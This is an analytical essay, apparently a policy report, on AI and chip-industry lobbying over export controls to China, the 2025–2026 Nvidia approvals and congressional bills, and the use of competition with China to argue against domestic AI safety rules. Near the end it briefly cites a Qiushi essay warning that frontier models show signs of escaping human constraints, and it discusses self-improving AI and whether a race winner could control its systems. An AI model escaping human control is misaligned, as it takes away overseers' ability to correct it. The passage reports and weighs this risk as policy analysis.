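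These totals are a poor guide to which companies get the China policy they want. Microsoft and Amazon together spent about $28 million on lobbying in 2025, more than five times as much as Nvidia, but they lost the fight over the GAIN AI Act after the White House sided with Nvidia. The bigger spenders also use much of their lobbying money on other subjects, such as children's online safety.

Even so, lobbying can be a bargain. If Nvidia's lobbying in 2025 raised its chance of winning a $50 billion Chinese market by one percentage point, the expected gain would be $500 million in sales, about 100 times what the company spent on lobbying. This calculation is hypothetical, and sales are not profits, but it shows why a chip company would keep lobbying even if its lobbyists usually failed.

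### What do the filings omit?

A lobbying report lists the subjects a company lobbied on but does not have to give the company's position on them. Nvidia's (2026) report for January to March 2026 lists the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, both of which concern chip exports. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the next quarter lists the same two bills. The companies disagree in public about selling chips to China, but the reports do not show this disagreement or the amount spent on each bill.

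The totals are not exactly comparable either, because Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from the tax code, while Anthropic and OpenAI use the lobbying law's definition. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put the three companies' combined spending for the third quarter of 2026 at about $7.5 million, but the amounts in the companies' own reports add up to $5.8 million.

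Some lobbying money is harder to trace. ICCR, an association of investors that presses companies on social issues, notes that Nvidia named four trade associations it supported in 2025 but did not disclose how much of its money they spent on lobbying. Nvidia also did not disclose its payments for lobbying by social welfare groups, which are nonprofits that can campaign on political issues.

Election spending is recorded separately from lobbying, and some of it is never disclosed. AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That is far more than they spent on registered lobbying.

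### Influence outside the lobbying reports

Company executives can meet people most lobbyists cannot. On 3 December 2025, while Congress was finalising the defence bill, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and leading lawmakers in Washington. The law generally counts someone as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for a client, so a chief executive can make the company's most important appeal without registering. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) describes the industry's method as spending record sums, visiting the White House and flattering the president.

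Companies also hire lobbyists who have worked in government. Four of the five lobbyists listed in Nvidia's report for early 2026 had held federal jobs. One had been legislative director for Representative Michael McCaul, a China hawk who chaired the House committee that oversees export controls. Hiring a lawmaker's former aide helps a company learn which arguments might change that lawmaker's mind.

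Trade associations let companies make a case without putting their own names on it. In 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, argued in a paper that new competition laws would threaten national security. Twelve former security officials made a similar argument in a letter. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, reports that a Politico investigation found all 12 had ties to organisations supported by or linked to big technology companies.

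Advisory commissions bring executives into government more openly. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it and invested in AI startups during that time.

The commission's final report, in 2021, asked for a large increase in federal AI research, which would have helped companies like those its members worked for. Congress needed people who understood AI, and many of them worked for companies with money at stake. But the report also recommended that the United States and its allies stop selling China the most advanced chipmaking machines, which was bad for the companies that make them. When the commission closed that October, Schmidt started a privately funded successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project,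 with the same leadership and stated goals.

Company leaders also advise Trump. Issue One reports that Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen sit on a White House advisory council. The venture investor David Sacks advised Trump on AI in 2025 while he and his firm still controlled more than 400 investments in AI-related companies.

### Who funds the advocates?

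The funders of advocacy groups and think tanks also have interests. Groups worried about AI safety joined China hawks in supporting the GAIN AI Act. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a major funder of AI safety work and gives away money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has supported the Institute for Progress, which favours chip controls and publishes estimates of the compute gap with China. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic.

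On the other side, Facebook helped found and fund the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements warning that new technology laws would help China. AI companies can usually outspend the groups that want regulation, though philanthropists fund many of those groups and POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the pro-oversight Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money" opposes regulation.

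A funder's interests are a reason to check a group's work, but they do not make its figures wrong. The Institute for Progress may have overestimated the compute gap, and comparing its estimate with Epoch AI's data and other independent counts would show whether it did.

### Can a company profit from a policy and still be right?

Nvidia's *Public Policy Engagement* (2025) says the company takes part in politics to advance its own long-term interests and those of its shareholders. Any large company could say the same. This motive explains why Nvidia argues for chip sales, but it doesn't show whether the company's arguments are correct.

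A hypothetical example shows how much to discount a company's word. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that selling a certain chip to China is safe. An independent expert would call the sale safe 80% of the time if it were safe and 20% of the time if it were not. If the expert calls it safe, the official should raise the estimate to 80%.

Now suppose the seller would call it safe 99% of the time if it were safe and 95% of the time if it were not. Hearing the seller say so should barely change the official's mind:

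0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 51%

Because the seller profits from the sale, its assurance is almost no evidence that the chip is safe, but the profit does not make the sale more dangerous. With the same numbers, if the seller admitted that the chip was unsafe, the official should put the chance of danger at about 83%, because a seller would rarely say that. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer that warns against selling chips to its competitors.

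Nvidia and Anthropic both argue that China would win in AI if the United States chose the wrong policy. Nvidia warns that Huawei will win if America refuses to sell chips to China, while Anthropic warns that Chinese labs will catch up if America sells them. Because the companies use the same argument to support opposite policies, it is better to check their evidence.

#### Nvidia's case for sales

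Some of the factual claims made for selling chips to China look weak. During the debate over the GAIN AI Act, Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones. But in November 2025 Huang told investors that the Nvidia chips in cloud data centers were sold out. Howell expected Chinese chipmakers to meet demand at home and soon compete with American companies abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations' estimate of China's chip production suggests that this is years away.

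Nvidia's claim that export controls encourage China to build its own chips is more plausible. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have a stronger reason to buy from Huawei and help it improve. But Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so it would probably keep supporting Huawei even if Nvidia could sell freely.

#### Anthropic's case for controls

Good evidence supports Anthropic's claim that chip controls hold back Chinese labs. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. But Chinese labs are still only months behind US labs.

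It is harder to show that slowing China makes the United States safer. Anthropic argues that an authoritarian government could use powerful AI for repression and war. But the company has an obvious commercial reason to give that danger more weight than the chance that controls will worsen relations with Beijing.

Anthropic's willingness to lose money is some evidence that it is sincere. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies under Chinese control, wherever they were based, and it says it lost several hundred million dollars in revenue as a result. It has also kept arguing for controls that Nvidia, its supplier and investor, opposes. But a reputation for taking security seriously could help Anthropic win other customers.

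The policy Nvidia recommends is also the one that earns it the most, so the company has not had to make a comparable sacrifice for its position. This makes Huang's sincerity harder to test but does not show that he is insincere.

The same problem arises with politicians. Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes Nvidia's headquarters, supports selling China chips that are less powerful than America's best. His wife bought Nvidia shares, according to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet. Khanna says he has no conflict of interest because the shares are in a diversified trust from her family that he does not control. His view might come from the shares, his constituents or his own judgement, and his voting record would look the same in each case.

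## Did lobbying change the rules on selling AI chips to China?

Lobbying probably helped Nvidia win permission to sell better chips to China in 2025, although President Trump also had his own reasons to allow the sales. It was much less effective in 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was still close to Trump, but congressional leaders agreed in early December to put three new sets of chip controls into the annual defence bill.

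### The H20 chip, April to July 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the rules of October 2023 stopped it from selling more powerful chips there. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20 too, which in practice stopped sales. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences.

Huang had met Trump a few days before that announcement. The meeting may have helped persuade Trump, but access to him was not enough by itself. Huang had also attended a $1 million dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, in early April, and the administration still restricted the H20 that month. The dinner came up when Huang testified to the Senate in December 2026 (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)).

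Trade talks explain the H20 decision at least as well as lobbying does. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, aircraft and missiles. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began requiring licences to export several of them, and some car factories ran short of magnets. In June the two governments agreed that China would allow more rare-earth exports and the United States would relax some of its own export restrictions. The decision came a month later, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that it was part of the deal over magnets.

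Lutnick's account is not conclusive, because any government would rather describe such a decision as a bargain with China than as a favour to a company. But the order of events is consistent with his account, and the shortage of magnets gave Beijing leverage.

Lutnick's second reason was that he wanted to sell China enough chips to keep its developers dependent on American technology. Programmers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch to another make, so on this theory the sales would slow the rise of Chinese competitors. The two reasons are compatible, since the trade talks could explain why the administration acted in July, and the dependence theory could explain why officials thought the drawbacks of the sales were acceptable.

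In August the administration added an unusual condition that Nvidia give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had negotiated it down to 15%.

### The GAIN AI Act, late 2025

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, was the lead sponsor of the GAIN AI Act, a bill to put American chip buyers ahead of those in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Supporters presented it as an "America first" measure, hoping to win over the administration, but White House officials urged Congress to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). Congress left the bill out of that December's defence package.

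Nvidia had built up a large lobbying operation by then. It went from four lobbyists and $90,000 in spending in 2022 to 34 lobbyists and nearly $5 million in 2025, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. The company also worked through the Semiconductor Industry Association, which spent a record $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025 and had Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, on its board. An unnamed former official of the association told CBS News that Nvidia would not even let the association tell policymakers that it recognised their national security concerns. If this one person's account is right, Nvidia was using a group that represents about 20 companies to push its own position.

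It is hard to tell how much the lobbying mattered once the White House had sided with Nvidia. The administration had its own reason to oppose the bill, which would have limited what the president could offer China just as he was considering a bigger sale. Nvidia may have persuaded the White House, or the White House may already have agreed.

### The H200 decision, December 2025

On 8 December 2025, five days after meeting Huang, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The H200 was better than any Chinese chip, and Trump approved the sales despite objections from lawmakers and defence analysts (The Korea Times, *Nvidia scandal may test fragile US-China truce, experts say*, 2026).

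Nvidia still could not sell China its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. Trump had earlier suggested that he was open to selling China a weakened version, but senior cabinet members opposed the idea, The Straits Times reported.

There are four main explanations for the approvals of 2025, and each has a weakness.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's lobbying | Both approvals came within days of a meeting between Huang and Trump | Huang's access did not prevent the H20 restriction or win approval for Blackwell |
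| Trade bargaining | The H20 approval followed a deal on rare earths | The H200 approval came after a truce was already in place |
| Keeping China dependent on US chips | Officials argued for it in public | It gives no reason for the government to take a share of the revenue |
| Trump's own preferences | He bargained over the government's share himself | They do not explain why his administration restricted the H20 and then reversed itself |

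The truce in the second row dates from 30 October 2025, when Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in South Korea. China suspended a new and much broader set of rare-earth controls for a year. When Trump approved sales of the H200 to China five weeks later, neither government announced a Chinese concession in return. He may still have approved the chip to preserve the truce, since China could bring the controls back.

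The government's 25% share of revenue from H200 sales has no security purpose, because charging for permission to sell the chip doesn't make it any less useful to the Chinese military. The share makes more sense as a deal struck by a president who likes to show that the government got something. It also gave the government a financial interest in the sales. On $10 billion of sales, it would collect $2.5 billion, about 500 times what Nvidia spent on lobbying in 2025.

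Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, questioned Teter in private in December 2026. Afterwards he said lawmakers had learned that Trump dealt personally with Huang over the government's share of H200 sales, according to Truthout's *Hawks Weaponize Nvidia CEO Scandal to Push Harder Line on China* (2026). Meeks opposes Trump and was describing a closed session, but his account fits what Trump said about the H20. In the same article, Paul Heer, a former US intelligence officer for East Asia, says Trump believes he can manage relations with Xi through deals. If so, Trump might have allowed chip sales to China even without Nvidia's lobbying.

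Huang also gave $25 million towards Trump's new White House ballroom. In The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, Meeks says the gift came months before the H200 approval. The timing looks bad, but it does not prove that the approval was given in return. Amazon and Microsoft were also on the White House's list of ballroom donors, but they lost the GAIN AI fight.

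Government records could separate these explanations better than the timing does:

- **Drafts of the H200 decision.** If officials had prepared the approval before Huang's visit on 3 December, the meeting mattered less than it seems.
- **Notes from the trade talks.** These would show whether Chinese negotiators ever asked for the H200, or offered anything for it.
- **Security assessments.** An analysis from before the decision, concluding that the sale was safe, would support the official reasoning. One that officials wrote afterwards would not.

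Some of this may soon become public. The Senate Banking Committee wants Lutnick to testify on 17 December 2026 and has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear, as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

On present evidence, trade bargaining best explains the H20 approval. The H200 approval seems to have come more from a president who wanted to make deals and a chief executive who had access to him and could offer one. Lobbying probably influenced which deal the president chose and when he made it.

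### Was it a good idea to sell the chips?

None of this shows whether the sales were bad policy. The strongest argument for them is Nvidia's warning that a closed market helps Huawei, which could use its guaranteed customers to improve its chips, then sell them abroad and set technical standards for other countries. The Business Times points out that the scandal of November 2026 does not weaken this argument, because the argument does not depend on anything Huang did.

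Supporters of sales also argue that revenue from China pays for research that keeps American companies ahead. They add that the smuggling of chips past existing controls does not show that stricter controls would let fewer through.

The best reply is that Huawei can sell almost everything it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market, because Chinese AI companies want more computing power than Chinese factories can supply. Each H200 sold to China therefore adds to the country's total compute and takes little business from Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations' estimate of Chinese production suggests that this addition could be large.

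The case against sales looks stronger for now, but it will weaken if Chinese factories catch up with demand, because Nvidia's chips would then start to replace Chinese ones. How soon the factories can catch up depends largely on whether China can get better chipmaking machines. Huawei may end up with a protected market whatever Washington does, since Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

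### Congress tries again, January to September 2026

In January 2026, about a month after the H200 decision, the House Foreign Affairs Committee made the next attempt to tighten the rules. It voted 42–2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a say over chip exports (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Nvidia had got what it wanted from the president, but it had persuaded almost nobody on the committee, which oversees export controls.

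However, members can vote for a bill in committee to look tough at little political risk, because they know that party leaders may never bring it to the floor. Earlier efforts had stalled partly because of the White House's alliance with Nvidia and other technology companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*.

The defence bill offered a way round that problem. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that by mid-July lawmakers were moving to add the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to the Senate's version. This was nearly four months before the Nvidia scandal, so the scandal cannot have prompted the bills.

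In late September, Nvidia and its competitor AMD asked the administration to press Congress to drop the AI OVERWATCH provisions and change the Chip Security Act, according to a Politico report summarised by Asianet Newsable. The same approach had worked in 2025. The companies argued that very broad limits would push China to develop its own chips faster, and industry officials said some of the requirements would be hard to carry out.

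They had unusual access at the time. The week before, Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had sat at Trump's table at a White House state dinner for Xi. Huang was about to attend a meeting on AI with Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson.

### The Nvidia scandal and Huang's testimony

In early November, news organisations reported that Jensen Huang had had a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. She had been a senior executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company that bought Nvidia chips. US authorities suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. *Why Nvidia is a war over "America First"* (Croucher, 2026) notes that this is unproven, and Beijing has called the espionage allegations unfounded. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he never gave her confidential information and did not believe she was a spy.

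The suspicions about Megaspeed matter more for export policy than the relationship does. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 whether the company had diverted Nvidia chips to China, and the Justice Department now leads the inquiry. Megaspeed says it follows the law. Nvidia says it stopped new shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. When the scandal broke, Nvidia's spokesman said Commerce had not yet blacklisted the company. According to an AI-generated summary of *How the Nvidia spy scandal revealed the AI arms race*, by Sanger, Mickle and colleagues, the scandal has since led to Megaspeed's blacklisting.

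Huang resigned on 12 November and got his job back 11 days later. During that time, the government lobbied Nvidia. Trump phoned Huang twice, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the company's board about his return, as Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

At the hearing Huang conceded that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He blamed a supply chain in which the chips passed through "our customers' customers' customer", and said Nvidia had never knowingly diverted any. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. Saying it did not know about diversion may not fully protect Nvidia, because export law treats deliberately avoiding the facts as a form of knowledge.

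Huang's admission deserves more weight than his denials because it hurt his own company's case. But officials learned little from it. Researchers already believed that smuggling was a major source of China's compute, and the Commerce Department had been looking into Megaspeed for two years.

Huang and his critics both argued that the US had to win the AI race. Huang's written statement said "America must win the global AI competition", and Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opened the hearing by saying that losing the race was not an option (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

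Huang also told the committee that America should always get the most advanced chips first. This is the principle behind the GAIN AI Act, which a year before he had called "even more detrimental" than the Biden administration's worldwide chip limits. When Banks challenged him, Huang said he did not recall the remark or know the details of the bill. The two positions would be compatible if he thought the bill was badly written, but he did not make that argument.

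### What would the three bills do?

On the day of the hearing, Scott became the last lawmaker to approve adding the three measures to the final defence bill, according to Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland. As of 5 December, Congress had not released the final text or voted on it.

| Bill | What it would do | Main companies affected |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and limit Chinese firms' use of such chips in foreign data centers | Nvidia, AMD |
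| Chip Security Act | Make Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad | Nvidia, AMD, overseas data centers |
| MATCH Act | Have US officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking machines, then apply US controls to foreign companies' sales | ASML, Tokyo Electron |

The version of the AI OVERWATCH Act introduced in the House would have required the Commerce Department to tell Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could then have blocked a licence by passing a joint resolution. But a president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would normally need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale the president wanted.

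The ban in the later version would cost Nvidia little at first. It starts with Blackwell chips, one generation above the H200, which Nvidia was already not allowed to sell to China. The company had also stopped selling H200s there. It still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, according to Eastland.

Nvidia and other companies had said that tracking chips was untested and might not be possible. A few days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out AI chips to use its own tracking software. The announcement makes the earlier objection less convincing, although software that works for honest customers may not stop a smuggler who tries to defeat it. Industry executives also say that the Chip Security Act's tracking rules would discourage export deals of every kind, according to the Wall Street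 Journal article that Hindustan Times republished. That could hurt American companies building data centers abroad.

The MATCH Act could cost its targets more. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year. Foreign toolmakers did win one concession. An earlier draft would have stopped them from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the agreed version lets them do so with US permission.

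### Why did access stop working?

The fights of 2025 and 2026 make a useful comparison because the company, its goal and even the type of bill were the same.

| | Late 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed controls | GAIN AI Act | AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts |
| Nvidia's lobbying | $5.0 million over the year | $4.7 million by the end of September |
| Huang's access to Trump | Met him on 3 December | Trump helped him get his job back |
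| White House position | Lobbied against the bill | Suggested changes without endorsing the bills |
| Result | Congress left the bill out | Leaders agreed to include all three |

Nvidia spent at least as much in 2026 and had at least as much access to the president, so neither can explain why it lost. Several other things changed at about the same time, and their effects are hard to separate.

The scandal hurt Nvidia while negotiators were settling the final text, the stage at which the company had won the year before. On 12 November, the day Huang resigned, Johnson said there was "a developing consensus" in Congress for limiting chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). But Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, which also gave Republican leaders a reason to settle the terms themselves before Democrats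 took control in January.

The White House also behaved differently, adding provisions on foreign data centers to the AI OVERWATCH Act and giving technical advice on the MATCH Act, as The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Trump's preferences may explain much of this. He had repeatedly said China should not get Blackwell chips, so he would give up very little under a ban on them. The GAIN AI Act, by contrast, could have interfered with the H200 sales he was about to approve.

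The choice of bill mattered too. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace, in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), that Trump wanted more defence spending and money for the war in Iran, and would have to accept almost anything in the bill that provided them. Huang's friendship with Trump was more useful when Trump could decide alone than when he needed something from Congress.

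Supporters of controls should meet the same standard as Nvidia. Anyone who thinks a good relationship with the president is a poor reason to allow chip sales should also reject a chief executive's private life as a reason to ban them. The suspicions about Megaspeed are relevant to the Chip Security Act because they raise doubts about whether sellers can keep track of their chips. Senator Pete Ricketts cited Megaspeed when he called for Congress to pass the MATCH Act, which he sponsored, but the suspicions have almost nothing to do with the Dutch and Japanese machines that bill covers.

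Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports tighter controls, suggested that Congress vote on the three bills separately from the defence bill to show how seriously lawmakers took the issue. Separate votes would also have shown more clearly whether each measure had support on its merits.

In the article Truthout carried, Tobita Chow, who founded the campaign group Justice Is Global, says that hawks have gained by presenting the issue as national security against corporate corruption. He fears that the two countries will form closed economic and military blocs, which would make war more likely. The danger is worth considering because earlier chip controls led China to retaliate. The scandal gave the bills a better chance of passing, but they had already been under discussion for months, and many of their supporters had wanted stricter controls for years.

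Passing the bills would not end Nvidia's influence either. Commerce would still have to write the tracking rules and decide which licences to grant, and both parties say its export office has too few experts. Three people told CBS News that Teter spoke to senior officials, including Lutnick, several times a day.

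## How is competition with China used to argue against AI rules at home?

American companies and politicians often say that AI rules at home would help China. This is one form of the race argument, the claim that the United States must adopt or reject a policy because China would otherwise win in AI. When Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, announced a hearing in May 2025, he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

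Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI rules slow American developers down.
2. China will not slow its own developers down.
3. If the United States lost its lead, the harm would be grave and hard to reverse.
4. The United States should therefore drop the rules, or stop the states from passing them.

The argument also assumes, though people rarely say so, that losing the lead would be more dangerous than whatever the rules would prevent. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects every part of it.

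### Do AI rules slow American developers?

How much a rule would slow AI developers depends on what it requires. Making them wait months for a licence would clearly slow them, but the frontier AI bills that Congress and Utah considered in 2026 required much less. Utah's HB 286 would have applied to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would also have let whistleblowers sue.

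If a company needed 25 full-time staff to comply with such a law, at $500,000 each, compliance would cost $12.5 million a year. That estimate is a rough guess. It would be 2.5% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties, and about 0.1% for a company with $10 billion in revenue. None of these duties would make a developer wait for permission to release a model.

The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, gave a much larger figure in November 2025, estimating that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that this depends on CCIA's own assumptions. Even if the estimate is right,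 it mostly reflects how quickly American businesses start using AI, and is little evidence about whether American labs will stay ahead of Chinese ones.

CCIA's better argument is that state AI rules conflict. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, says conflicting definitions and requirements are hardest on small companies and could lead some services to leave certain states. This is a reasonable case for a single national standard, but it does not depend on competition with China.

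Abiri goes further and argues that good rules can speed companies up. A British programme that let financial firms test products under supervision cut their approval time by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These examples show that regulators can speed up approvals, but not that companies move faster with a regulator than without one.

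Abiri also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's weakness in technology less on its digital rules than on its bankruptcy laws, immigration policy and small capital markets. But he concedes that badly designed rules can be expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and affected small banks most.

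The first premise is therefore true of some possible rules, but little evidence suggests it is true of the disclosure and reporting rules American legislators have mostly been fighting over.

### Would China slow down?

In January 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and he thought China obviously would not.

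China already had binding rules. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many generative AI services to the public. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months while regulators assessed it, according to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whose work Abiri cites. By March 2025, 346 services had registered.

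This makes it hard to say China has no AI rules, but it is weaker evidence that Beijing would match American safety rules. The Chinese rules mostly cover what chatbots tell the public, and they require companies to uphold "core socialist values". The government also softened them before they took effect, dropping a general licensing requirement from the draft. Angela Huyue Zhang, another legal scholar, argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American ones. Beijing has shown that it will accept delays for the sake of political control, but not yet for other kinds of safety.

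Chinese officials have recently said more about the risks of AI. In April 2025 the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, told the Politburo that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", though he also urged officials to master advanced chips. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. These statements don't show that Chinese developers will have to do anything differently. But a government that fears losing control of AI has its own reasons to regulate it, whatever Washington does.

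It is also unclear whether China is running the race that American politicians describe. Its AI+ Initiative, the most detailed national plan, does not mention AGI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI, but they have far less money and compute than their American competitors.

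American talk of a race may make Chinese restraint less likely. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

### Would a few months' delay decide anything?

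In September 2026, Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The third premise holds only if something like this is true, because a lead that nobody can keep would not justify much sacrifice.

Abiri argues that leads in AI disappear too quickly to matter. On a popular ranking of chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. He also cites a general knowledge test on which the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024, but models can get similar scores on an easy test even if one is more capable. By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, which suggests that the American lead has been small but persistent. *The Great AI Game*, a 2026 paper from an Austrian foreign policy institute, describes a similar pattern, in which open models regularly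 catch up with the leading ones within a few months.

How much a rule reduces the American lead depends on the type of delay it causes. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and a new law requires an extra month of safety testing before each model is released. Developers can work on the next model during the testing, so the lead drops to six months and stays there.

Now suppose that the law slows the research itself, so that American progress runs at 95% of its former speed while Chinese progress continues as before. The lead then shrinks by 0.05 months every month, and it lasts

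7 ÷ 0.05 = 140 months

or almost 12 years. If the law slowed research by 20%, the lead would last 35 months. These figures probably overstate the damage, because Chinese labs learn partly from American models, and a slower frontier would slow them too.

A few months could matter much more if AI starts to improve itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. It predicts that AI systems will take over most AI research, so each improvement will speed up the next. Even a small lead will then grow until it is impossible to close, and the leader will use its AI to develop weapons that can disarm everybody else. If this is right, a one-month wait at the wrong moment could be a disaster.

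AI companies have used this idea to raise money as well as influence policy. An Anthropic pitch to investors, which Amadori and colleagues quote, said that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". At the end of 2026, Chinese models are still only months behind the frontier. The prediction could still come true, since AI systems already do a lot of the engineering at AI companies.

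The dominance doctrine also assumes that the winner can control what it builds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that this may be false, so a country could win the race and still lose everything. Abiri adds that carelessly released American models would themselves threaten security because they could help others carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

The race with China is hard to use as an argument against a safety test that delays AI by a month. People who expect AI to advance steadily have little reason to fear the delay. Those who expect explosive progress do have a reason to fear it, but they also have an unusually strong reason to want the test.

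A defender of the race argument can reply that testing in America achieves nothing if a less careful Chinese lab reaches the same capabilities first. This is a serious point, but general statements about beating China don't establish whether a particular test is worth requiring. That depends on how much the test would reduce the danger, how much it would reduce the American lead, and whether Chinese labs would in fact be less careful.

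### The argument before there were AI bills

Technology companies were arguing that restricting them would help China well before Congress considered regulating chatbots. In 2018 a photographer took a picture of the notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had brought to a Senate hearing. His planned response to any suggestion of breaking up Facebook was that American technology companies were a "key asset for America" and that a break-up "strengthens Chinese companies". His deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, said the next year that nobody was going to break up China's companies.

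The AI Now Institute has tracked this argument through debates on competition and privacy. In 2022, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce warned that a federal privacy bill could make American companies less competitive in "a global race with China". But around that time, the Chinese government was fining Alibaba and Tencent under its own competition law and had been adding data protection rules. Congress did not pass the privacy bill or the main competition bills of that period, though many others also opposed them.

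The argument spread to AI safety with California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers to test powerful models before releasing them. Transformer reports that Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated reason was that it singled out the largest models without considering how people used them. A year later he signed a narrower law on frontier AI.

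### What companies asked for in the 2025 AI Action Plan

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its forthcoming AI Action Plan. The table shows how three developers used competition with China in their replies, which Abiri quotes at length.

| Company | How it described the competition | What it asked for |
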